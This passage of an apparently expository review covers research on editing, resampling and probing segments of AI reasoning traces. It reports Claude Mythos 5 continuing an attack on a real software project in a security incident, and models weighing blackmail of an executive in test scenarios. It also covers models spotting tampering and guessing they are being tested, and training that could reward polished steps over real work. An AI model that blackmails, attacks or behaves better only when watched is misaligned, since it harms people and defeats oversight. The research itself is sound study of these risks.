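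So a calculation can be decisive if the model is bad at it. Bachmann and colleagues didn't label their segments by function, so their work doesn't directly test the finding about planning and doubt. But it suggests that the finding depends on which steps a model can already do reliably, and that a weaker model or harder arithmetic could produce a different ranking.

They also point out that a flat stretch can still be useful. If a model can do a long multiplication every time, the potential won't change while it does so, but it still has to do the multiplication. Resampling can't distinguish such a passage from padding, because the model writes it again in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to prevent the model from writing the passage.

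Late spikes can also come from lucky guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without raising its potential, then gives the correct answer, 80, in words that more or less present it as a guess. An auditor who checked only the answer would count this as a success, as do benchmarks that give credit if any of several attempts is right.

Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening part of traces by Qwen3-32B and by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer. As little as 20% of a trace clearly improved its accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems, including some it couldn't solve before. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the habits of the model that wrote the trace, although traces from Qwen3-0.6B's own family helped more.

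### Cost

A full analysis of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' set takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the trace, assuming 100 rollouts per sentence that each regenerate half of the trace on average. Measuring resilience takes even more computing, because each return of the idea requires another round of resampling. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out monitoring a model while it works, and suggest reducing the computing by resampling only selected positions.

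Another option is to spread the rollouts over many traces. In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sampled one rollout from each sentence. One yes-or-no result provides almost no information about a single sentence, but they also grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the results within each cluster, which gives a usable estimate of that kind of sentence's effect. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection, and mentions of skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. This design can't identify which sentence changed the decision in a particular trace, but it is probably the better use of the same compute for questions about a model's general habits.

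*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects to resampling partly because it takes a lot of compute, and partly because it lets everything after the sentence change, so the result is no longer about the text the model wrote. Its method instead hides parts of the existing trace and measures the effect on the sentences already there. This is preferable when the question is whether the model relied on a sentence when writing a given later one, while resampling is preferable when the question is where the model would have ended up without the sentence. The paper also says that resampling gives no scores between pairs of segments, but the sentence-to-sentence version of resampling does.

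For AI agents, which may work for hours, researchers have used much coarser starting points. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. To rerun the episode at the UK AI Security Institute, the researchers edited a summary of the model's earlier work, the kind that agents use to continue a long task, and restarted the model from there in a simulation, rather than resampling from points within its reasoning. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of editing. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. This method measures the effect of the edited information as a whole, but doesn't identify which sentence of the model's reasoning,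 if any, the attack depended on.

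## What happens when segments are rewritten, inserted or deleted

In resampling, the model generates the replacement text, but some experiments need a specific replacement. To test whether a model would catch the false statement "The digit 6 is 1110 in binary", a researcher has to insert it into the trace, since the model might not generate it even once in a thousand attempts.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took traces that had reached the right answer, split them at blank lines, and cut each one off about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They then made one of seven edits at the cut and had the same model write eight new endings. They used nine open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic, which produced about 2.9 million endings.

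The table shows the median change in trace length over the nine models for each edit, not counting the inserted text. A Qwen model without reasoning training wrote the new steps and the paraphrases.

| Edit | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step | +6% |
| Paraphrase everything so far | −37% |
| Insert random characters until they fill a third of the step | +18% |
| Replace the step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
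| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace the step with the opening of a trace on another topic | +35% |

### Recovery and its cost

Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight endings reached the right answer. By this measure, most models recovered nearly every time, whatever the edit. Edits near the start did more damage than later ones, probably because they left the model fewer correct steps to rely on.

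Inserting wrong steps lowered the smallest model's accuracy much more than the others'. In one test on logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model write a paragraph after each. QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

In another test, a different model continued the trace after the edit. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces. The 1.5B model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% it reached with its own. Recovery appears to depend much more on the model that continues the trace than on the one that started it.

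Recovering can take a lot of extra text. After the Wikipedia paragraph, traces grew by 229% on average, though two models account for much of that. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than four times as much after every kind of edit, even when the added step was correct, so its extra length probably has little to do with repairing damage. The medians in the table are a better guide to how much text recovery adds.

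The choice of problems limits what these results can show. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, so that they could attribute later failures to the edit. But a problem that a 1.5B model can solve is usually easy for a 32B model, which may be able to ignore the edited trace and start again. Models might recover much less often on problems they can only just solve. The selection could also make the 1.5B model look worse at recovering than it is, because it may have solved some of the problems by luck, and some of its failures after an edit would then have happened without one.

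Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. But the paraphrase covered the entire trace up to the cut, which at the 90% point is nearly all of it, while every other edit changed a single step. Some paraphrases also changed the reasoning. GPT-5.1 judged between 92% and 98% of a sample to be equivalent to the original, depending on the subject. Paraphrasing only one step at a time would show whether a change in style alone lowers accuracy.

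Models do much worse when the text they continue from contains none of their own work. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started the traces of distilled DeepSeek models with a complete passage of bad reasoning. The passages contained empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated or slightly altered question, or an incorrect solution to the right question. When asked to judge such passages, the models recognised most of the rambling and off-topic ones, but their accuracy dropped when the same passages opened their own traces. The larger models were more likely than the smaller ones to continue a short off-topic opening.

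The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Von Recum and colleagues left correct reasoning in place before the edit, whereas many of the passages that Yang and colleagues used ended with a wrong answer already boxed, which the model could copy. Yang and colleagues also kept questions that the models couldn't solve, which made their set harder. A model that can usually repair a wrong step may therefore still be unable to recover when the reasoning it is given is wrong from the start.

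### Does doubt help?

After every edit except paraphrasing, the models in the first study tended to express doubt almost immediately. When the Wikipedia paragraph appeared in the middle of a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the problem.

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model check the 20 sentences after each edit for doubt about the preceding text. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits, though least after a correct step, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered the share to 6.8% in the paraphrased text, and it was still only 7.6% when the model resumed writing. The paraphrase had removed the hesitations, and the model continued in the same assertive style.

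The researchers conclude that doubt is a central recovery mechanism. The paraphrasing result supports this only weakly, because paraphrasing changed much more than the amount of doubt. In a more direct test on the logic problems, they appended the word "Wait" to the edited text. With edits at the 10% point, the addition raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 20.5 percentage points after the opening on another topic, 3.2 after the Wikipedia paragraph, 3.0 after paraphrasing, and about 1 after a wrong step or a false fact.

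Prompting the model to reconsider helps a lot when it would otherwise follow the new topic. The gain after paraphrasing suggests that some of the damage comes from losing expressions of doubt, though the gain had shrunk to 0.2 by the 90% point. Most models already recovered from wrong steps almost every time, often by writing "wait" themselves. That left little room for improvement, so the tiny gains after wrong steps don't show that doubt is useless there.

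Yang and colleagues found a different pattern when they appended "But wait, let me think again". The phrase helped most after incorrect solutions and full solutions to the altered question, and only a little after the other passages. Even where it helped most, the models were still far less accurate than when they solved the question from scratch. Their models had much more room to improve on incorrect solutions. On off-topic text, perhaps "wait" is more useful when there is earlier on-topic reasoning to return to.

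In the ReasonOps study, Lee and colleagues found that reflective segments such as backtracking were more common in wrong traces than in right ones. This is compatible with doubt being helpful, because models express doubt more often when something has already gone wrong.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces and makes a slip in 20 of them. It expresses doubt in 16 of the 20 traces with a slip and in 8 of the 80 without one. After a slip, doubt raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 60%. Without a slip, the chance is 95% whether or not the model expresses doubt. The 24 traces with doubt end correctly 72% of the time, and the 76 without doubt 91% of the time. Someone who only counted labels would conclude that doubt is harmful, even though in this example it makes a right answer more likely after a slip and never makes one less likely.

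Von Recum and colleagues edited every trace in their experiment, so they compared only traces that had been disrupted. Doubt was slightly more common in those that ended correctly, as it would be among the 20 traces with a slip. This would also explain why Lee and colleagues found the excess of reflective segments only on easy problems. Most attempts at hard problems run into trouble, so hesitation doesn't reliably indicate which attempts will fail.

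More doubt is not always better, since a model could also doubt correct steps and abandon right answers. The "Wait" test is more informative than any count of doubtful sentences because the researchers chose where the doubt appeared, so its position did not depend on the state of the solution.

### Sentences the model might have written

An edit may leave the answer unchanged because its content doesn't matter, or because the inserted sentence fits so badly that the model ignores it. Macar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing on-policy and off-policy edits. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have generated the new text at that point, given everything before it. Other edits are off-policy, including most handwritten sentences.

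The researchers used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They tried to make the model less likely to expose private information by inserting a sentence that raised a doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence or an alternative, or that called for a pause or questioned the plan. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand, took some from other models' traces, and took the rest from unrelated points in the same model's traces. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of possible next sentences and kept those closest in meaning to the intended one.

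The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail and whistleblowing, while the resampled ones had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100% for some targets. Macar and colleagues made these edits at the five most influential positions in each trace, but found a similar pattern at random positions.

They also had the text immediately around each insertion classified. The label "acknowledged" means that the model referred to the inserted sentence but continued its original line of reasoning.

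| Source of the sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
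| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |

The gap between resampled and handwritten sentences is much smaller for the immediate plan. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only 2.7 percentage points more often. The handwritten, off-policy sentences still changed it more than 60% of the time, so the models did not simply ignore them, but the final outcome stayed about the same.

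One reason may be that the new plan is not always better. In an example from Macar and colleagues, the model is thinking about the passcode that the executive Kyle needs to start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", it turns to exploiting Kyle's affair instead. This counts as a change of plan but brings the model closer to blackmail.

A resampled sentence would have the same effect if a researcher typed the same words in the same place, so any advantage it has must come from its wording and position. Resampled sentences can refer to the idea just before them, as in "However, that's speculative", while a stock line such as "But I'm not sure" could mean almost anything.

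Selection may also contribute. Resampled edits are available only at positions where at least one candidate expresses the intended idea, while a researcher can insert a handwritten sentence anywhere. The positions where a model is likely to generate an ethical objection may also be those where an objection most easily changes its behaviour. Comparing the two kinds of sentence only at positions where both are available would remove this difference.

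High likelihood alone doesn't seem to make an edit effective. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to them, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. On mathematics problems, though, the local results favoured handwritten sentences, which changed the plan 64.7% of the time and had no effect 9.2% of the time, against 55.1% and 32.3% for resampled ones. Resampled sentences had a slightly higher average on a separate score for the size of the local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a remark about strategy does.

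### An experiment with the opposite result

Another group reported nearly the opposite ranking in 2026. They monitored traces as models wrote them and compared three ways to change the models' behaviour, in tests that included a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek-R1. Inserting fixed text at random positions generally worked best. Resampling had little effect, and more rounds of it didn't help.

This experiment used "resampling" differently from Macar and colleagues, who picked out sentences that expressed a new idea, such as an ethical concern. The second group watched for words such as "leverage" and "pressure" in the blackmail scenario. When one appeared, they had the model rewrite the passage until the word was gone or it had made ten attempts. The model could pass this test by expressing the same plan in other words.

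Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the possible next sentences at some point in the trace mention "leverage", and 85% of the rollouts that continue from them end in blackmail. Another 30% express the same idea without the word, and 80% of their rollouts end in blackmail. The remaining 10% raise an ethical concern, and 20% of their rollouts end in blackmail. Without intervention, the model blackmails Kyle in 77% of rollouts. Rejecting sentences that mention "leverage" reduces this to 65%, and selecting those that raise an ethical concern reduces it to 20%. Both procedures use only text that the model produced itself.

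This would explain why resampling did so badly in the second experiment, and it fits the earlier finding that some ideas have high resilience and come back after being removed. But it doesn't explain why fixed text worked well in that experiment and had almost no effect for Macar and colleagues. The amount of text could be one reason. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of an inserted sentence, while the second experiment could repeat its text throughout the trace, on average about once in every tenth of the trace. The wording could be another reason, since a direct instruction to change course is harder to ignore than "Actually, I'm not sure about this."

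To find out which ranking is right, someone would have to run all the methods on the same prompts with the same number of insertions, and include resampling both by meaning and by forbidden words. Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that vague off-policy sentences can greatly understate an idea's influence, and that a model's own sentences change little if the selection doesn't require a different idea.

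### Whether models notice edits

The four open models that Napa and colleagues tested were poor at detecting edits to their traces. The researchers altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the models weren't warned, they did no better than chance and didn't comment on the changes. When told that someone might have altered the trace, they did modestly better than chance, but often by too little to be statistically significant. On two of the three sets of questions, most results stayed at chance even when the second half of the trace was missing.

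The models detected edits in other models' traces about as well as in their own, so they seem to have been looking for oddities in the reasoning rather than recognising their own style. According to Napa and colleagues, an earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) also found that models rarely flagged edits, though they did so more often when an edit contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

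In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it. On one set of general questions, the models located an inserted, irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. In one of the exceptions, Kimi K2.5 worked out that a step was missing because the trace covered answer options A to G and then skipped to I.

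Detection depended heavily on the inserted sentence being off topic. When the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the argument, the models' accuracy at deciding whether the trace had been edited fell well below 50%. This is an odd score on a balanced yes-or-no test, since always answering "no" would get 50%. Perhaps the scoring program failed to find an answer in some responses and marked them wrong.

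Closed models may detect inserted reasoning more often. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted reasoning in favour of the other option and let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't accept inserted text in its actual reasoning trace, so they put a block labelled as thinking at the start of its visible reply.

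When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text) of 67.6%. It never flagged unaltered text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the altered cases. With more explicit questioning, that share rose to 95%. The model also moved away from the inserted preference 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it didn't flag the text as foreign.

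A model may stop following inserted text without having detected the insertion. All the models resisted much more often when the text opposed their usual choice than when it supported it, so some of the resistance may just be disagreement with its content. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model stopped following it.

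Such reactions can distort an experiment's results even if the model doesn't detect the tampering. Suppose a false step would lower a model's accuracy by 40 percentage points if the model had written it in its own words. If a researcher inserts a clumsily worded version and the model rejects it in half of the rollouts, the measured drop is only about 20 points, and the step looks half as influential as it is. The researcher can't correct for this by discarding the rollouts in which the model mentions the edit, because many models reject the step without mentioning the edit.

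A model that does suspect tampering creates a worse problem for safety tests. It may infer that somebody is testing it and behave better than it otherwise would. Wang and colleagues looked at tests that start a model partway through a series of harmful actions to see whether it continues. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the earlier messages, it disowned them in 88% of cases. If a model stops the harmful actions in such a test, its developers can't tell whether it would also have stopped had it believed that the actions were its own. (The 88% figure has no matching false-alarm rate, because it is hard to get the model to produce comparable misconduct of its own.)

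Some of the clues models use to判断 whether a text is their own are unrelated to the reasoning. In one set of transcripts, the software that reloaded the messages had added hidden formatting tags, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed or disowned the messages. Anyone who edits a trace should inspect the exact text that reaches the model, and run the same procedure on an unaltered trace to see whether the handling alone changes the result.

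## Practical uses of segment-level editing

Engineers also edit traces to use less compute or get better answers, whether or not they learn anything about the model. Such an edit is worth making only if it works better than simpler methods, such as asking the model to be brief.

### Stopping early

Models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. *Step-Tagging* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect when a model has reached its answer by labelling its reasoning steps. The program cuts the trace at blank lines as the model writes, merges very short pieces, and uses small classifiers to recognise 13 kinds of step. The stopping rule sets a limit on the number of steps with a chosen label. If the label is "verification" and the limit is five, for example, the program halts the model at its sixth verification step. It then appends a statement that the model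 is confident and allows 100 more tokens for the final answer. The researchers chose the label and limit on training problems, separately for each model and, on one benchmark, for each level of difficulty.

The stopping rule reportedly cut token use by 20 to 50% at comparable accuracy, but prompts that simply told the models not to be verbose or over-check saved 20 to 60%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule and one of these prompts each saved R1-Distill-Llama-8B about 41% of its tokens, and accuracy was higher with the rule (79.9% against 75.4%). On QwQ-32B, the largest of the three models, the prompts did better.

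The successor, described by Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, has a more general rule. The researchers interrupted models after every step and made them answer. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through, on average. Before that point the models often restated the problem or recalled definitions, which the researchers call constructive steps. Afterwards they wrote more verifications and conclusions, called evaluative steps. If C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far, the program tracks

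R = C / (C + E)

and stops the model once R has been below a threshold for five steps in a row. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model has written six constructive steps. The fifth evaluative step brings R down to 6/11, or 0.55, and the model stops four steps later unless R recovers. Steps of other kinds leave R unchanged.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. DEER, an earlier method, ends the reasoning once the model is confident enough in its answer, so it needs access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

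| Method | MATH-500: saved | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: saved | GSM8K: accuracy | GPQA: saved | GPQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | – | 88.2% | – | 94.9% | – | 54.5% |
| TRACES, threshold 0.5 | 27% | 88.0% | 26% | 94.2% | 13% | 58.1% |
| TRACES, threshold 0.6 | 41% | 85.8% | 40% | 93.0% | 27% | 54.0% |
| TRACES, threshold 0.8 | 65% | 75.2% | 58% | 89.9% | 47% | 46.9% |
| DEER | 63% | 85.4% | 73% | 92.5% | 48% | 42.4% |

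Cutting a quarter of the tokens barely lowered accuracy on the two mathematics sets, but cutting more than half lowered it considerably. DEER did much better than TRACES on those sets when the savings were high. TRACES did better on GPQA, although that test had only 158 questions, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

TRACES compares least favourably with a fixed token budget, set as a multiple of the model's average trace length on each benchmark. The budget uses no labels, yet it matched TRACES or beat it by up to 2 to 4%. Belkhiter and colleagues reply that setting the budget requires knowing the typical length in advance. TRACES has a real advantage in not needing this, but its threshold also needs adjusting. Accuracy fell by as much as 14% on harder competition problems, and the researchers recommend lower thresholds for such tasks.

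The rule also assumes that checking seldom changes the answer. On the 66666 question, the model changed its answer from 20 to 19 only because of a cross-check, so a program that treats checking as a sign that the work is done might well have returned 20.

### Deleting scratch work

One can also let the model finish but delete text it no longer needs. This saves memory, because the computer otherwise stores activations for every token of the trace. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each stretch of scratch work in a "try" block, followed by an "outcome" block with its conclusion. In the short 66666 trace, sentences (4) to (7) could be a try block, and the outcome might be "The leading zero does not count, so there are 19 bits."

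The researchers made the training data from a million existing mathematics traces. A program split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each piece in a sentence or two. On average, a try block had 689 tokens and an outcome had 103. The researchers first trained models on these traces in the ordinary way. In a second round, they blocked attention to each try block once its outcome was complete, so the models learned to continue without it. At inference, a program deletes each try block at the same point.

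Here the outcome's stored activations stay in place, unlike in the previous section's edits, where the model recomputed everything after the change. The model computed these activations while it could still attend to the scratch work, so later steps can use information that the outcome's words don't contain.

Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 71.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks after ordinary training on the traces, and 73.6 after training on the same traces in the new format without deletion. A control with meaningless filler in place of the outcomes scored 72.2, so nearly half of the gain may have come from the longer traces alone. With deletion, the average fell to 67.2, below the score from ordinary training. The loss was largest on the 2024 AIME problems (63.3 to 46.7, or five of the 30 problems) and smallest on TheoremQA (54.9 to 53.8).

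Sarwar and colleagues report that the method saves about 85% of context but loses some accuracy. They calculated the saving from the average lengths of the blocks in the training data. Their software was much slower than standard programs for running models, so the method doesn't yet give a practical saving. They attribute part of the lost accuracy to crude cuts and poor summaries. If an outcome leaves out the conclusion of its try block, the model can't go back to find it.

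### Correction by people

A person who spots a bad step could correct it and let the model continue. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool for doing this. GPT-4o arranges a DeepSeek-R1 trace as a tree of topics, and the user can edit, add or delete entries. Hippo also pauses where the trace includes a guess about something the user would know, such as a travel budget. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its response from the edited reasoning.

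Sixteen people used Hippo and an editable plain-text version of the trace. The plain-text version is a fair baseline because it separates the value of Hippo's layout from the value of being able to edit. On seven-point scales, participants rated Hippo higher for control over the reasoning (5.75 against 4.19) and for making sense of it (6.44 against 5.19). Satisfaction with the response did not differ significantly (6.06 against 5.50). Participants were somewhat more confident in their decisions with Hippo (p = 0.049), but this is weak evidence because the study compared nine ratings.

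Participants seldom edited unless Hippo asked them a question. With plain text, only four of the sixteen typed in their own experiences or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." The study used personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality, so it couldn't measure whether editing made the answers more accurate.

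*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on GSM8K of 91.7% with its editing tool and 74.8% without it. The 24 participants worked with Llama-2-70B, an old model, and those with the tool could delete reasoning steps or add their own. In one case, the model counted the legs of a farmer's animals correctly, then added two for the farmer, and the user deleted that step. However, people without the tool could only accept the answer or start again. Someone who knows that the farmer doesn't count could just as easily have corrected the total or told the model in a follow-up message. The paper's reference list also gives the wrong authors for well-known work, which is another reason not to rely on its numbers.

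Follow-up messages are the most important baseline for segment-level editing because every chatbot user can already send them. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes a claim-checking tool in which users comment in ordinary language and a model turns their comments into edits to the reasoning trace. One participant found normal conversation easier and took a couple of rounds to realise that the tool was changing the existing reasoning. Another saw the tool misinterpret a comment and make a wrong edit, after which the reasoning was hard to correct.

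A model may return to a conclusion even after a correct edit removes it. *Answer Engineering* (2026) tested automatic rewriting on medical cases where the model was supposed to work through the evidence before naming a diagnosis. In one failure, the model kept jumping to a diagnosis of sudden inner-ear hearing loss, however often the program rewrote the step. The edits only delayed this diagnosis, which had high resilience in the sense used earlier.

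### Training on what a step does

Developers can also use information about individual steps to train a model, so that its traces don't need editing later. Process reward models score each step by whether it looks correct. By that standard, each line of the repeated decimal arithmetic in the 66666 trace should get the top score, even though the repetition only produced 419,430 again.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, measure a step's effect instead. (This is not the Li whose group used Schoenfeld's labels.) They don't edit the text, because the model may write the deleted content again. They change the weights:

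1. Cut the trace just before the step and make the model answer at once. Call the prefix h and the answer a.
2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step after h, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to the original's.
3. Compare how probable the original and the altered copy find a after the same prefix.

The step's credit is

c = | ℓ_original(a | h) − ℓ_altered(a | h) |,

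where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's T tokens:

ℓ(a | h) = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(aₜ | h, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

If the answer is a single token and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the credit is ln 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the same credit, and the answer doesn't have to be correct, so credit measures a step's influence, not its helpfulness. Neither measurement includes the step's text. Li and colleagues assume that a model given the prefix already predicts the next step and uses that prediction when predicting the answer.

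The measure has some support. Answers changed much more often when the researchers suppressed high-credit steps than when they suppressed low-credit ones. Accuracy on 25 unrelated questions was similar in both cases, so the difference doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model.

Altering the weights for every step during training would take too much computing, so the researchers measured credit in 1,000 correct traces per model, marked the top 40% of steps as "high", and trained a classifier to predict the mark from the text. They start with an existing reward scheme that rewards correct traces and favours short ones, then use the predicted marks to adjust how the reward applies to steps within correct traces. The reward is therefore not proportional to a step's measured effect. When a correct trace does better than the model's other attempts, its low-credit steps get only 50 or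 70% of the usual reinforcement. When it does worse, usually because it was long, its high-credit steps are not penalised.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for two distilled DeepSeek models.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Reward for correct, short traces | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
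| Step scores based on attention | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| Interventional step credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

The headline figure is a 62% cut in tokens for the 7B model, but the proper baseline is the second row, which already shows nearly all the gain in accuracy. Step credit mainly shortens the traces further, by 41% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller. Replacing the change of weights with a simpler perturbation left accuracy about the same but made responses longer, so the more elaborate measurement does seem to help keep responses short.

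Other researchers edit traces to produce training examples. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) start from a failed attempt and look for steps where the model was unsure, favouring early ones. They show the model the reference answer, ask for a fundamentally different step at that point, and then let it finish without the reference answer. They keep the trace if its final answer is right, so a trace that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step would also get into the training data. For the same number of traces, the method solved 37% more of the problems the model had failed than sampling from scratch did, using nearly the same compute per solved problem.

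The edits can be tiny. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor program finds the first place where a trace breaks an instruction, such as one to reason in Chinese, and replaces a few tokens until the model complies. The corrected spans average fewer than two tokens, and the training applies only to those spans.

### Writing to suit the labeller

If labels affect training, a model could learn to write steps that get good labels without doing the work the labels stand for. Early stopping alone doesn't create this pressure, because the labels aren't used to update the model's weights. The step-credit method does create some, because its classifier judges importance from the text and training favours whatever the classifier marks as high. If the classifier has learned to associate importance with a confident tone or displayed equations, the model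 may learn to use them more often.

The method limits how much reward a model can gain from polished wording alone, because the classifier's marks count only when the answer is correct, and longer traces still receive less reward. Li and colleagues had a separate model assess the shortened traces. It rated them less redundant than those from the attention-based method and, on most benchmarks, more valid. But that model also judges the text, so polished wording could raise its ratings as well as the classifier's. A better test would be to measure the credit of steps in the trained model's traces again by altering the weights, and check whether the classifier still predicts it as accurately as before.

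The semi-structured reasoners discussed earlier show that well-formed reasoning can still lead to wrong answers. When Leng and colleagues only prompted a model to use their format, without rewarding it for passing the structural checks, it passed nearly all of them on rule tasks but got more than two thirds of the answers wrong. Training that rewards passing could widen this gap between form and correctness, particularly on tasks where no program can check the final answer.

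### Useful edits and explanations

People judge all these edits by their results, but an edit can succeed for reasons other than the one its designers intended. Belkhiter and colleagues interpret the fall in R as a change from constructing an answer to evaluating it. That interpretation may be correct, but the success of their stopping rule is poor evidence for it because a token budget that ignores the labels performs equally well.

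If a model fails a problem and then solves it after someone replaces step 4, step 4 may not have been the mistake. On one benchmark, Aichberger and colleagues found that replacing a step with a deliberately different one solved 170 previously failed problems, while randomly resampling a step, with no instruction to make it different, solved 148. Many of the failed attempts evidently needed only some change in the reasoning, so the original step may have been sound.

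## Comparing labels with the model's internal activity

People and language models assign the labels by reading the text. A trace can read as a plan, a calculation and a check even if the model's computation doesn't divide that way. To find out whether the labels also match something inside the model, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. They train it on some labelled segments and test it on others. If it predicts the labels correctly, the activations contain information about them in an easily extracted form, although the model may not use that information.

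### Reading labels off the activations

Bogdan and colleagues averaged the activations in the last layer of their 14-billion-parameter model over each sentence, then trained a probe on the averages. On held-out traces, the probe recognised 79% of the uncertainty-management sentences and 74% of the calculations. But calculations contain digits and uncertainty-management sentences often start with "wait", so a program that only counted words might also do well.

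Jeong and colleagues tested this possibility with the eight operations that GPT-5 had labelled in correct traces from three models. For each operation c, they found a direction in the space of activations:

d_c = (μ_c − μ_other) / ‖μ_c − μ_other‖.

Here μ_c is the average for training segments with label c, and μ_other is the average for all other segments. They first compressed the thousands of activations into seven numbers. A new segment's score for an operation is how far it lies along that operation's direction. They report the results as AUROC, which is the same as the AUC explained earlier.

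| Model | From position alone | From words alone | From activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The position classifier uses only which part of the trace a segment is in, and the word classifier uses only how often each word occurs in the segment. Both score much higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the classifier that uses the model's activations scores higher still.

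Several checks make it unlikely that the probe relies on a few telltale words. It still scored 0.919 for Qwen3-8B on segments containing vocabulary typical of a different operation. It scored 0.917 on segments that were mostly digits and mathematical symbols, though there were only 49 of these and arithmetic was the hardest operation to recognise. When Jeong and colleagues compared only segments from similar positions in the trace, the scores stayed above 0.91. They also tracked common words such as "of" and "so" through the layers. Each word's activations were similar across operations in the early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers.

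The method works better on some sets of labels than on others. As a control, GPT-5 labelled passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as questions, responses, speculation and so on. Probes for these labels averaged 0.551 across the layers, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning operations with the same number of examples per label.

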